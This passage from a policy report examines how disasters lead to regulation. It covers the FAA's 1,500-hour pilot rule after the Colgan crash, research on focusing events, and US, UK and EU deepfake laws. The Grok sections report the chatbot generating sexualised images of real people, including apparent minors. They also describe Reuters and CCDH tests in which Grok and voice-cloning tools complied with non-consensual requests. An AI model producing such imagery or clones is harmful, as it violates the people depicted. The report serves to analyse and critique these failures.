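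A better argument for the rule is that pilots may lack experience of particular conditions. On the cockpit recording, the first officer said she had never seen icing conditions before joining Colgan. But she had done most of her flying around Phoenix, Arizona, where another few hundred hours would have taught her little about ice.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, had to carry out the requirement whether or not it agreed. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) separated the costs and benefits of the hours requirement from those of the training the agency added. The figures are present values, which discount future costs and benefits.

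| | Cost | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500-hour certificate for co-pilots | $2,213 million | None identifiable |
| Credits that let some pilots qualify with fewer hours | Saves $790 million | Not estimated |
| New training course and aircraft-specific qualification | $139 million | $252 million |

ALPA (2026), the largest pilots' union, considers the hours requirement a success. It reports nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the change and a 99.8% fall in the fatality rate between 2010 and 2024. But the requirement did not take effect until August 2013, so the comparison includes three years in which airlines could still hire co-pilots below the minimum. No US passenger airline had a fatal crash in the four and a half years between the Colgan accident and that date. The 2010–2024 period also includes new training and fatigue rules, and it ends just before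 two accidents in 2025.

Evidence from accidents and training gives the rule little support either. In one set of 50 major US airline accidents from 1991 to 2010, only two first officers had fewer than 1,500 hours, and investigators did not blame pilot performance in either case. This does not prove that inexperience is safe, since low-hour pilots may have flown only a small share of flights. Other researchers found that newly hired pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer needed less extra training than those with more. Many of the lower-hour pilots came from the military or university aviation programmes, so the quality of their earlier training may explain the result.

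American Action Forum's *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety* (2012) notes that pilot error was the main cause of three fatal regional airline crashes in the previous decade, and that all six pilots had more than 1,500 flight hours. Its author worked with a regional airline. The regional airlines wanted cheaper pilots, while the pilots' union had an interest in making pilots scarcer. The Air Current suggests that this scarcity may have helped safety a little by giving pilots more power to push back against their employers.

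The same law produced two rules that matched the investigators' concerns more closely. U.S. Congress' *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010* (2010) directed the FAA to require training in recognising and recovering from stalls, and extra training for pilots who had done badly in tests. The FAA's resulting *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) also required training in monitoring a flight. These measures addressed the captain's reaction to the warning, his record of failures and the crew's inattention.

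To address fatigue, the Act required the FAA to limit pilots' working hours based on "the best available scientific information" and to consider the time of day, the number of landings and the time zones crossed. The captain had slept in the airline's crew room on two of the three nights before the crash, and the first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots but could not tell how much it mattered. Its members debated listing fatigue as a contributing factor and decided against it, according to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*. The case for a fatigue rule therefore rested more on earlier accidents and sleep research than on Colgan. The FAA published the rule in January 2012. Officials estimated that it would cost $297 million and bring benefits of $247–470 million, a much closer balance than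 for the flight-hours requirement.

The hours requirement does poorly on the four questions. It did not address the causes the NTSB identified, and the FAA could find no safety benefit to justify its cost. It was in force before any further crash of the same kind, but that matters little if it would not have prevented one. Congress also wrote the number into law, so the FAA can reduce it only by giving credit for training that it believes improves safety more than the missing hours would. The FAA gave this credit to military pilots and aviation graduates. Werfelman's *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* reports that pilot groups opposed a later request by Republic Airways to hire graduates of its own programme with fewer hours. The FAA refused the request.

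The training and fatigue rules were better targeted, and their costs were more reasonable, but they came late, as investigators had been asking for both since the 1990s. The FAA can revise them as research improves, without a new act of Congress. Nobody has isolated their effect on accidents, because fatal airline crashes are too rare and too many things changed at once.

### Whether the investigation came first

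The 1,500-hour rule appears to support the explanation. The House of Representatives had put the number into U.S. Congress' *Airline Safety and Pilot Training Improvement Act of 2009* (2009) months before the NTSB adopted its report in February 2010. Congress passed the final law in August 2010, a month before the FAA's expert committee on co-pilot qualifications gave its recommendations. The changes to operator training after Three Mile Island also fit the explanation, because they followed an inquiry that found training to be a central problem.

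However, the 2009 House bill also contained the stall training, the extra training for struggling pilots and the fatigue limits. Lawmakers wrote the good and bad provisions at the same time, so timing cannot explain the difference between them. The better provisions differed in where they came from. In 1995 the NTSB had recommended fatigue limits based on sleep research, in 1996 training for sudden losses of control, and in 2005 programmes for struggling pilots. The FAA had proposed a new training rule in January 2009, a month before the crash. Investigators had no comparable record of recommending a minimum of 1,500 flight hours.

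The Oil Pollution Act fits the explanation less well. Both chambers of Congress had passed versions of the bill in 1989, and the NTSB did not adopt its report on the Exxon Valdez until the end of July 1990, less than three weeks before the president signed the Act. Yet the liability provisions seem to have worked well. Lawmakers did not need to know exactly why the ship had run aground, because liability leaves owners to find the weaknesses in their own operations. Liability only works if the authorities can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it. INPO is another partial exception, since utilities had begun to set it up before the Kemeny Commission reported.

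Good investigations also achieve little if nobody has to act on their findings. The NRC did not act on the warning from Davis-Besse, and the FAA left the NTSB's fatigue recommendations unresolved for over a decade. In November 2009, nine months after the Colgan crash, the FAA withdrew an old proposal on pilots' working hours that it had never adopted.

Three accidents are too few to establish a general rule, but they favour a modified version of the explanation, in which rules that specify a remedy do better when they draw on causes investigators have found repeatedly, even if the report on the latest accident is unfinished. A single investigation can show why one aircraft crashed, but not how often the same problem causes other crashes. To find that out, the FAA reviewed ten years of accidents and identified 58, with 99 deaths, that its new qualification and training standards could have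 prevented.

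## What studies across many disasters find

Three accidents can suggest why some rules worked better than others, but not how often disasters lead to laws or what those laws usually look like. Researchers have studied larger groups of disasters to try to answer those questions, though there are fewer such studies than one might expect. Carpenter and Sin complained in 2007 that hardly anyone had examined the idea that crises cause regulation, even though almost everyone accepted it.

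### How a disaster becomes a rule

Thomas Birkland, the political scientist who defined potential focusing events, also studied what organised groups do after one, notably in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). In normal times, industries that prefer the existing rules have the advantage, because they are well organised and most voters have little reason to learn about a rare danger. After a disaster, everyone learns about the danger at once. Groups that want change present the disaster as proof that current policy has failed and try to draw more people into the debate. Their opponents try to contain the issue, for example by calling the event a freak accident. The outcome therefore depends partly on who is already organised. Environmental groups mobilise after oil spills, whereas the main advocates after earthquakes are scientists and engineers.

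Alarm can also spread without much organisation. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. After a striking event, people who know little about the risk adopt what others seem to believe (an informational cascade), and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval (a reputational cascade). Both make the danger more prominent in public discussion, so examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade.

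A cascade can mislead people even if they all reason sensibly. Suppose a hazard is minor, and each resident of a town has a private clue with a two in three chance of being right. They give their opinions in turn, following their own clue if the evidence is tied. If the first two people have misleading clues, both call the hazard serious. A third person with a correct clue should still agree with them, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that reasons the same way, so their opinions don't reveal their clues. Overall, the town has a one in five chance of settling on the wrong answer, although the majority of 100 private clues would almost certainly be right.

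Some people start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein cite environmental groups that publicised the toxic waste at Love Canal, and business advocates who publicised huge damages awards to win support for changing liability law. They think such campaigns can be harmful but can also overcome public indifference to a neglected problem. They propose safeguards including peer review, cost-benefit analysis, a public website about risks, and more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands.

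Dutch officials use the term "risk-regulation reflex" for a similar problem inside government. An incident happens, journalists ask who allowed it, and ministers promise that it will never happen again. Officials then write a rule to eliminate that one risk, whatever the cost. The Dutch Risk and Responsibility Programme, a government project, cites an outbreak of legionnaires' disease after a flower exhibition, which led to rules costing businesses and government hundreds of millions of euros. Van Tol (2016) points out in *Dutch Risk and Responsibility programme* that politicians often assume citizens demand complete safety.

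Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident may be a more serious example. Modelers estimate that radiation from the accident will cause perhaps 130 cancer deaths worldwide. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that as many as 4,500 more people died of cold because the shutdown raised electricity prices and households used less heating. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the shutdown was meant to prevent another accident, and nobody knows how likely one was.

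These examples show that overreaction happens, but not that it is typical. The Dutch government's scientific advisory council, WRR (2012), left open whether a general reflex exists and pointed out the lack of evidence. To find out whether disasters usually change policy, researchers have to count things such as votes or laws.

### Votes in Congress after five disasters

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) tested whether disasters change how members of the US House of Representatives vote. The study covers Love Canal, which became national news in 1978; Three Mile Island; the 1984 gas leak that killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India; the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident; and Exxon Valdez.

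Kahn used 380 House votes between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had identified as important. Fifteen of them came soon after one of the five disasters and dealt with the same hazard. The model, slightly simplified, was:

P(pro-environment vote) = aᵢ + cₜ + B × (1 for a disaster bill, otherwise 0) + ideology

Here aᵢ is representative i's usual tendency to vote for environmental measures, and cₜ is the effect of anything that influenced all environmental votes in year t. B measures how much more the same representatives supported disaster bills than other environmental bills in the same year. If disasters persuade legislators, B should be positive.

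| | Change in probability of a pro-environment vote |
|---|---|
| All five disasters | −5.4 percentage points |
| Love Canal | +15.1 points |
| Chernobyl | −27 points |
| All five, members with no corporate donations | +5.7 points |

On average, representatives were less likely to support the disaster bills. They were also 2.1 percentage points more likely to miss the vote, perhaps because some opposed a bill but did not want to say so while voters were watching. Support fell by 7.5 points for every additional ten percentage points of a member's campaign money that came from corporations.

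The most likely explanation for the negative average is that committed environmentalists used the disasters to propose more ambitious bills. Sponsors of disaster bills took the pro-environment side in about 73% of their votes overall, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. Using votes up to 1998, for which sponsors' names were available, Kahn found a 3.3-point gap in support, which shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.7 points after adjustment for the sponsor's record. This evidence is indirect, since nobody measured how strict the bills were.

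Kahn's result does not mean that disasters make new laws less likely, because a disaster can bring an ambitious bill to a vote it would otherwise never have reached, and some of those bills pass. The League's list also generally leaves out measures that nearly everyone supports. For example, it omits the House's 350–10 vote after Three Mile Island for more money to train nuclear inspectors. The average is also less precise than the number of votes suggests. Hundreds of members voted on each bill, but there were only fifteen disaster bills, and a badly drafted bill could lower support among all members at once.

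Kahn's data are more informative about how long attention lasts. Three Mile Island came up in congressional hearings 52 times in the 1979–80 Congress but three times in the 1987–88 Congress. New York Times coverage of the disasters fell to almost nothing within three years.

The response to Love Canal lasted much longer, because Congress created Superfund, a programme to clean up abandoned waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $30 billion on it by 2000. Kahn attributes the programme's size to the number of sites and the lack of active owners whom the government could press to clean them up. It is unclear whether the spending matched the risk. Kuran and Sunstein discuss Love Canal as a costly error of public judgment. Greenstone and Gallagher, whose 2005 study Kahn cites, could not rule out that cleanups had no effect on nearby house prices. But house prices are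 an imperfect measure, because buyers may not know about a health risk or may not trust the government to remove it.

### Storms and climate laws

Accidents are more likely where safety is poor, so places that have them may differ from other places. Storms are a better natural experiment because a country's laws have almost no influence on where they strike. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action*, used a series of storms that hit Western Europe in early 1990 to study mitigation laws, which aim to reduce greenhouse-gas emissions.

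They counted each country's climate-related disasters every year from 1980 to 2020 and looked for years more than four standard deviations above that country's average. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands passed this threshold in 1990. Twelve other Western European countries served as the comparison group. The estimated effect is a difference in differences:

(laws after − laws before, hard-hit countries) − (laws after − laws before, other countries)

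The second difference removes influences common to both groups, such as international climate agreements. The method assumes that without the storms, the number of laws would have changed by the same amount in both groups. From 1990 to 2000, the hard-hit countries' running totals of mitigation laws were on average 0.303 lower than this assumption predicts. That gap is slightly larger than the average total for all sixteen countries, 0.295, but it equals only about one law across the four hard-hit countries (4 × 0.303 ≈ 1.2).

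There are several reasons to doubt that the storms caused the difference. Neither group passed any mitigation laws in the 1980s, so their identical records are weak evidence that they would have passed them at the same rate later without the storms. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the estimate became positive and statistically insignificant. Galanis and colleagues also reran the analysis as if the shock had come in 1991 or 1992, using a broader count that included policies as well as laws. The estimates were about as large as for 1990, as one would expect if the countries differed for reasons unrelated to the storms. The count may also miss important measures. Denmark introduced a carbon tax in 1992, but the data show no mitigation law in any hard-hit country until 1997.

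The same three economists have since become more cautious. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, present the 1990 storms only as an illustration of a model, not as a test of it. The model explains how a disaster could make voters more worried about climate change and still lead to less mitigation. Voters' estimate of the future hazard is:

Ĥ = ρH₀ − αm + ψD + θψ(D − E[D])

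H₀ is the current hazard, ρ is the share of it that persists, and m is spending on mitigation, which lowers the hazard at rate α. D is 1 if a disaster happens and 0 if not, E[D] is the chance people gave a disaster beforehand, and ψ is how much a disaster should raise the forecast. The last term is overreaction, and θ sets its size. A disaster raises the perceived hazard by (1 + θ)ψ, so if θ is 0.5, people's estimate rises by 50% more than the evidence justifies.

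The disaster also makes the country poorer. What remains for people to consume is:

C = Y(1 − δD) − m − r

After a disaster, mitigation seems more valuable, but lost output and spending on reconstruction make each euro for it harder to spare. Mitigation falls if the pressure on the budget outweighs the increase in perceived value. A worse disaster strengthens both effects, and under some conditions the pressure on the budget grows faster when damage is very severe. Greater fear does not always increase mitigation either, because people who already think a disaster is very likely may be less reassured by a slightly lower probability.

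Most AI incidents will not destroy enough output for this budget squeeze to matter. But Galanis and colleagues also sketch a version in which attention is the scarce resource, and officials dealing with the emergency have less time for long-term prevention. That could happen after an AI incident too. It would also fit a study they cite, in which Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray examined communities after 15 extreme weather events in the United States and found that local governments adopted policies to cope with bad weather but none to reduce emissions. Those policies may have been worthwhile, but they did not address the underlying cause of the harm.

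### Hasty rules or no rules

*Policy Shock* examines what governments did in response to disasters, using ten case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. Some governments made cosmetic reforms that hid how little they had changed, while others reorganised agencies, required companies to disclose more, gave them stronger incentives or tightened standards. In the book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) argue that crises are neither necessary nor sufficient for new rules. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy did not lead to significant regulatory change. Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

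A government's ability to learn from a crisis depends partly on whether it can tell bad policy from bad luck. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) uses "policy regret" to mean the feeling after a disaster that officials should have recognised the danger and done more. Investigators have often found good reasons for this feeling. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, a congressional inquiry found that the levees' designers had planned for "standard" hurricanes, not the worst ones.

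But regret can also follow a sensible decision. Suppose 50 cities each build flood defences that fail on average once in 200 years, and stronger defences would cost more than the damage they prevented. On average, one of the 50 cities will flood every four years (50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 floods a year), and each time people will ask why it did not build higher walls. The flood alone does not show that the decision was wrong. The government has to compare the cost of higher walls with the expected damage across all 50 cities. US agencies have had to do this kind of analysis for major regulations since 1981, but if they underestimate extreme events, the analysis can justify a policy that people later regret.

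Carrigan and Coglianese (2012) make a related argument for delay in *Oversight in Hindsight*. Politicians tend to blame regulation first when something goes wrong, but any rule short of a ban leaves some risk. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, they think lawmakers should establish whether the regulatory system failed before changing it, because hasty reforms can contribute to later disasters.

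The legal scholar Roberta Romano makes a stronger version of this case about financial law in *Regulating in the Dark*, a chapter in the same book. Congress usually passes major financial laws during or just after a crisis, before anyone properly understands its causes. Markets then change, but the law is hard to repeal. Romano had earlier criticised the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom revealed a huge accounting fraud. Existing research gave little reason to expect several of the act's requirements, such as fully independent audit committees, to improve companies' performance. Romano recommends that crisis laws expire unless Congress renews them after a review, and that regulators be able to grant exemptions.

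John Coffee, another legal scholar, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reformers may get no law at all if they wait. Investors and taxpayers are numerous and poorly organised, so they can usually defeat the financial industry only while a crisis has the public's attention. Once attention fades, the industry regains its advantage and works to weaken the rules. An expiry date would help it do so, because supporters would have to get the rules passed again without a crisis.

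The evidence supports parts of both arguments. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the Oil Pollution Act all passed after a disaster ended a long delay, although the Acid Rain Program shows that a disaster is not always necessary. The rapid fall in hearings and news coverage that Kahn found also supports Coffee's worry about expiry dates, because a review five years after a disaster would probably take place when few people outside the affected industry were paying attention. On the other hand, the 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots shows the risk of writing a doubtful requirement into law with no easy way to change it. A reasonable compromise is for legislators to use the crisis to create a lasting duty or agency and leave detailed requirements to regulators who can revise them. This works only if the regulators have enough independence and money to resist the industry later.

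### Missing counterfactuals

All these studies have trouble establishing what would have happened without the disaster. Kahn can compare disaster bills with other environmental bills, but the disasters probably changed which bills existed. Galanis and colleagues have a comparison group, but only four hard-hit countries and very few laws. The cases in *Policy Shock* cannot show how often crises lead to reform, because the editors chose crises that were typically followed by some regulatory change.

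Disasters also don't happen at random. A serious accident is more likely where regulators are weak or equipment is old, and those same weaknesses may affect how a government responds. Much of this problem doesn't apply to storms, but the damage they do still depends on past decisions about buildings and flood defences, which is why Galanis and colleagues counted disasters instead of using the cost of the damage.

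News coverage is another source of selection bias. In 1986 a chemical spill in Basel, Switzerland, killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine but received relatively little attention. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the New York Times published about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than the amount of oil spilled would predict. Researchers who study famous disasters may therefore be measuring the effect of publicity as much as the effect of harm. Political campaigns can also create publicity, so an event may become famous partly because people were already pushing for a law.

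Another limitation is that counts of votes or laws do not show whether a rule addressed the main cause of harm or cost more than it was worth. To judge that, researchers would need to know how much harm would have occurred without the rule, including harm from disasters it prevented. They would also need to examine dangers that never produced a famous disaster, since governments may have overlooked some of them for that reason.

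## Deepfake scandals and the laws that followed

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. In January 2024, two deepfake scandals reached American lawmakers within a week. Voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice, and then sexual deepfake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social media platform X. The laws that followed are easier to judge than most laws passed after disasters, because several groups had collected figures on how people use deepfakes and who is harmed.

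### Who deepfakes harm

*The State of Deepfakes* (2019), a report by the Dutch security company Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them non-consensual pornography. Security Hero, which reviews identity-protection products, found 95,820 in 2023; 98% were pornographic, and 99% of the people in those were women. Both companies looked at videos on public websites, so they missed cloned voices on phone calls and the still images that teenagers share in private chats. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and about one in 17 said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them.

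Deepfake pornography also targets politicians. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The count includes some weak links, such as search results for pages whose content may never have existed. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images live on a site at the time.

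The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them taken down, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Extra searching is unlikely to explain a rise of that size, though the charity can count only what its analysts come across.

Election deepfakes have done much less measurable harm. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half were made without intent to deceive. They argued that the deceptive ones could have been replaced cheaply, and to much the same effect, by content made without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about politics and social issues its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024. The Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI content had changed the result of that year's US presidential election,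 but warned that the data were limited.

These findings don't rule out a rare but serious case. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, people circulated a fake recording in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, and nobody has established whether the recording affected the result. As with other rare hazards, a year without a serious incident is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

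### The Biden robocall and election laws

The New Hampshire calls went out on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, and told Democrats to stay at home. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for a rival candidate, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with commercial software. Kramer later said he wanted to push regulators to act on AI. If that is true, he staged a focusing event that succeeded in getting them to act.

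The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, adopted a ruling twelve days later and released it on 8 February. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers AI-generated voices. The Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" and generally requires the caller to get consent first. According to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the FCC could move quickly partly because it had already opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls in November 2023. JD Supra points out that the ruling did not ban all AI voices in robocalls, despite the headline on the FCC's news release.

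The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, which was illegal with or without AI. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The FCC's ruling on AI-generated voices probably matters more for fraud than for elections. The FCC (2024) mentioned criminals who use cloned voices for extortion, and it expected the ruling to help state attorneys general pursue them.

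Five US states had laws on election deepfakes at the start of 2024, and 28 had them by 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Some of these laws require a label, while others prohibit deceptive deepfakes for a period before the vote.

Federal judge John Mendez ruled against two California laws on election deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a fake campaign advertisement that imitated the voice of presidential candidate Kamala Harris, and Elon Musk shared it. Governor Gavin Newsom promised to make such videos illegal and signed several bills that September. One let people sue over deceptive election content and required parodies to carry a label, which would have filled the screen on Kohls's video because the letters had to be so large. Mendez blocked most of this law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel",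 and struck it down on free-speech grounds in August 2025. He also ruled against a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Minnesota's 2023 ban survived an early challenge, but the appeals court did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. The court found that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that the other challenger, a state legislator, had waited too long to ask for an injunction.

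Supporters of these laws argue that nobody can correct a fake in time if it appears the night before a vote. This is a good argument for a narrow rule against lies about when, where or whether to vote, which would have covered the robocall. It is weaker for California's law, which applied for 120 days before an election and covered satire that voters had months to discuss.

A tester would have exposed the weakness behind the robocall simply by asking the software for the president's voice. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tried to clone politicians' voices with six popular tools and got convincing results in 193 of 240 attempts (80%). By then ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the Biden recording, was blocking attempts to clone American and British politicians. But safeguards on commercial tools don't stop impostors from using freely available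 software.

The FCC's ruling was well targeted because it covered cloned voices in both political calls and scams. It added little burden, since callers already needed consent for recorded messages, and the FCC can revise it as technology changes. The state laws addressed a harm that has so far been small, and some of them restricted a lot of lawful speech. They came early, which would count in their favour if a serious election deepfake appeared later. In California, though, the courts corrected the problem by striking down the rules instead of narrowing them.

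### The Take It Down Act

The fake images of Swift spread on X in the same week as the robocall. One post received more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X removed it. Within days, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it that summer, but the House of Representatives did not.

The law that Congress did pass owed more to two teenagers, Elliston Berry of Texas and Francesca Mani of New Jersey. In 2023, boys at their schools made fake nude images of them and other girls, and both campaigned for a federal law. The House approved the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. According to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*, the ban on knowingly publishing real or AI-made intimate images without consent took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare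 for their duties.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

Research from before the Act suggests that a legal duty can make a large difference. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported as copyright violations within 25 hours, but none of the others during the three-week study. Copyright law gave X a strong reason to act on complaints, and nothing comparable existed for intimate images.

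The same incentive could lead platforms to remove too much. If a platform thinks a complaint has only a 1% chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of about $530 (0.01 × $53,088), which is probably far more than the platform earns from the image. A cautious platform will delete the image without looking closely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned before the Act passed that people could use it to remove lawful pornography, journalism or political criticism. US copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest its removal and penalises knowingly false claims, but the Take It Down Act's removal rules do neither.

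Supporters reply that a request must include a signature and a statement of good faith, and that wrongly removing a lawful image does less harm than leaving an abusive one up. A person whose lawful image is removed can usually complain or post it elsewhere, but a victim cannot recall copies that strangers have saved. Their argument is persuasive for most sexual images but less so for a news photograph, which someone powerful may want removed just before it matters. Congress could have reduced this risk by giving users a right to appeal removals.

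Data on how the duty works in practice are scarce. There appear to be no published totals for requests, removals or mistaken removals, and the Act doesn't require platforms to publish any. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites the day after the duty took effect. FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) advises platforms to give each request a tracking number and be ready to demonstrate compliance. In September, FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints about missed deadlines.

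### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI and built into X. Its text answers had already caused scandals. In late 2025, users found that they could post a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to undress the person in it, and X displayed the results publicly. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a "deluge" of such images, including images of minors.

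Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images posted by Grok at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from CCDH, which checked a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That implies only about 100 sexualised images of children in the sample, so sampling error alone could move the total by 20% in either direction. CCDH also counted any sexualised image, and many of these may not meet the legal definition of child abuse material. Even a much lower figure would be serious for one product over eleven days.

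X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026. A few days later it promised that Grok would stop editing images to undress real people where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

Britain and the European Union already had laws that should have made X consider the danger in advance. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X* explains that X also had to send the European Commission a risk assessment before deploying Grok features that critically affected those risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Companies can apparently leave a dangerous product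 out of their assessments, and in this case nobody corrected the omission until after the scandal.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In October, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom dropped the part of the case about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had made no provisional finding. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* also reports that Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover images generated that way.

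The British government acted faster against individual users. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, promised "as a matter of urgency" to make creating such images a crime, according to *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, and the offence took effect in February. Parliament had already passed the offence in 2025, so the scandal affected its timing more than its content. Britain has since adopted a 48-hour removal rule like the American one. Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU still has no fixed deadline.

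The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The EU also amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the same day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such tools off their services (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

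The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again in January 2026. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July to block that law. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, condemns both Grok's images and undressing apps but agrees with xAI that the law is unconstitutional because it covers far more than the abuse it was meant to stop. The EU's definition is narrower in one important respect, since it depends on whether an identifiable person consented.

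### What a test before release would have found

xAI's published testing concentrated on text. Its model card for Grok 4 (2025) reported how often the chatbot refused harmful requests and how much it knew about biology, chemistry and hacking. The card also described filters for requests involving child abuse material, and xAI's terms of use prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. But xAI appears to have published no test results for the image tool. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that only two or three people worked on Grok's safety team for most of 2025.

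Reuters showed how little effort a test would have taken. After X announced its restrictions, reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues who had agreed to take part, and asked Grok to sexualise them, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, about two weeks later. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) still cited the Reuters finding in its account of the Ofcom case.

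Even if Grok had complied with only one request in 20, a tester who made 55 requests would have had a 94% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁵⁵). Deepfakes are much easier to test for than biological weapons, because a tester can look at the picture. The exception is child abuse material, which is usually illegal to create even for a test. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations check whether AI models can produce it.

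Still, a test makes no difference if the company is content with the result. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for its image tool in August 2025, and a reporter for The Verge soon got it to make topless videos of Swift without asking for nudity. The company had months of warning before the larger scandal. A regulator could have demanded changes too, but only if it had looked for the same evidence and had the power to act on it.

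Testing does not solve the problem of websites whose purpose is to make nude images of people. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most popular ones were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU ban began. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. He and a colleague, Benjamin Shultz, tried ten sites with a realistic picture of an invented person. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the ban allows a system onto the market if it has "adequate technical safeguards". The sites mostly rely on a box that users tick to confirm consent. Mantzarlis suggests a legal scheme in which regulators test the sites with real photographs that people have donated.

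A first-day check can't show whether the ban will work. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Sites run from outside the EU will be harder to reach. At least two sent photographs to what they labelled Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download and run, so removing one site may do little to stop others from appearing. Regulators may achieve more by pressuring the search engines, app stores and payment companies that the sites depend on.

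### Whether lawmakers' effort matched the harm

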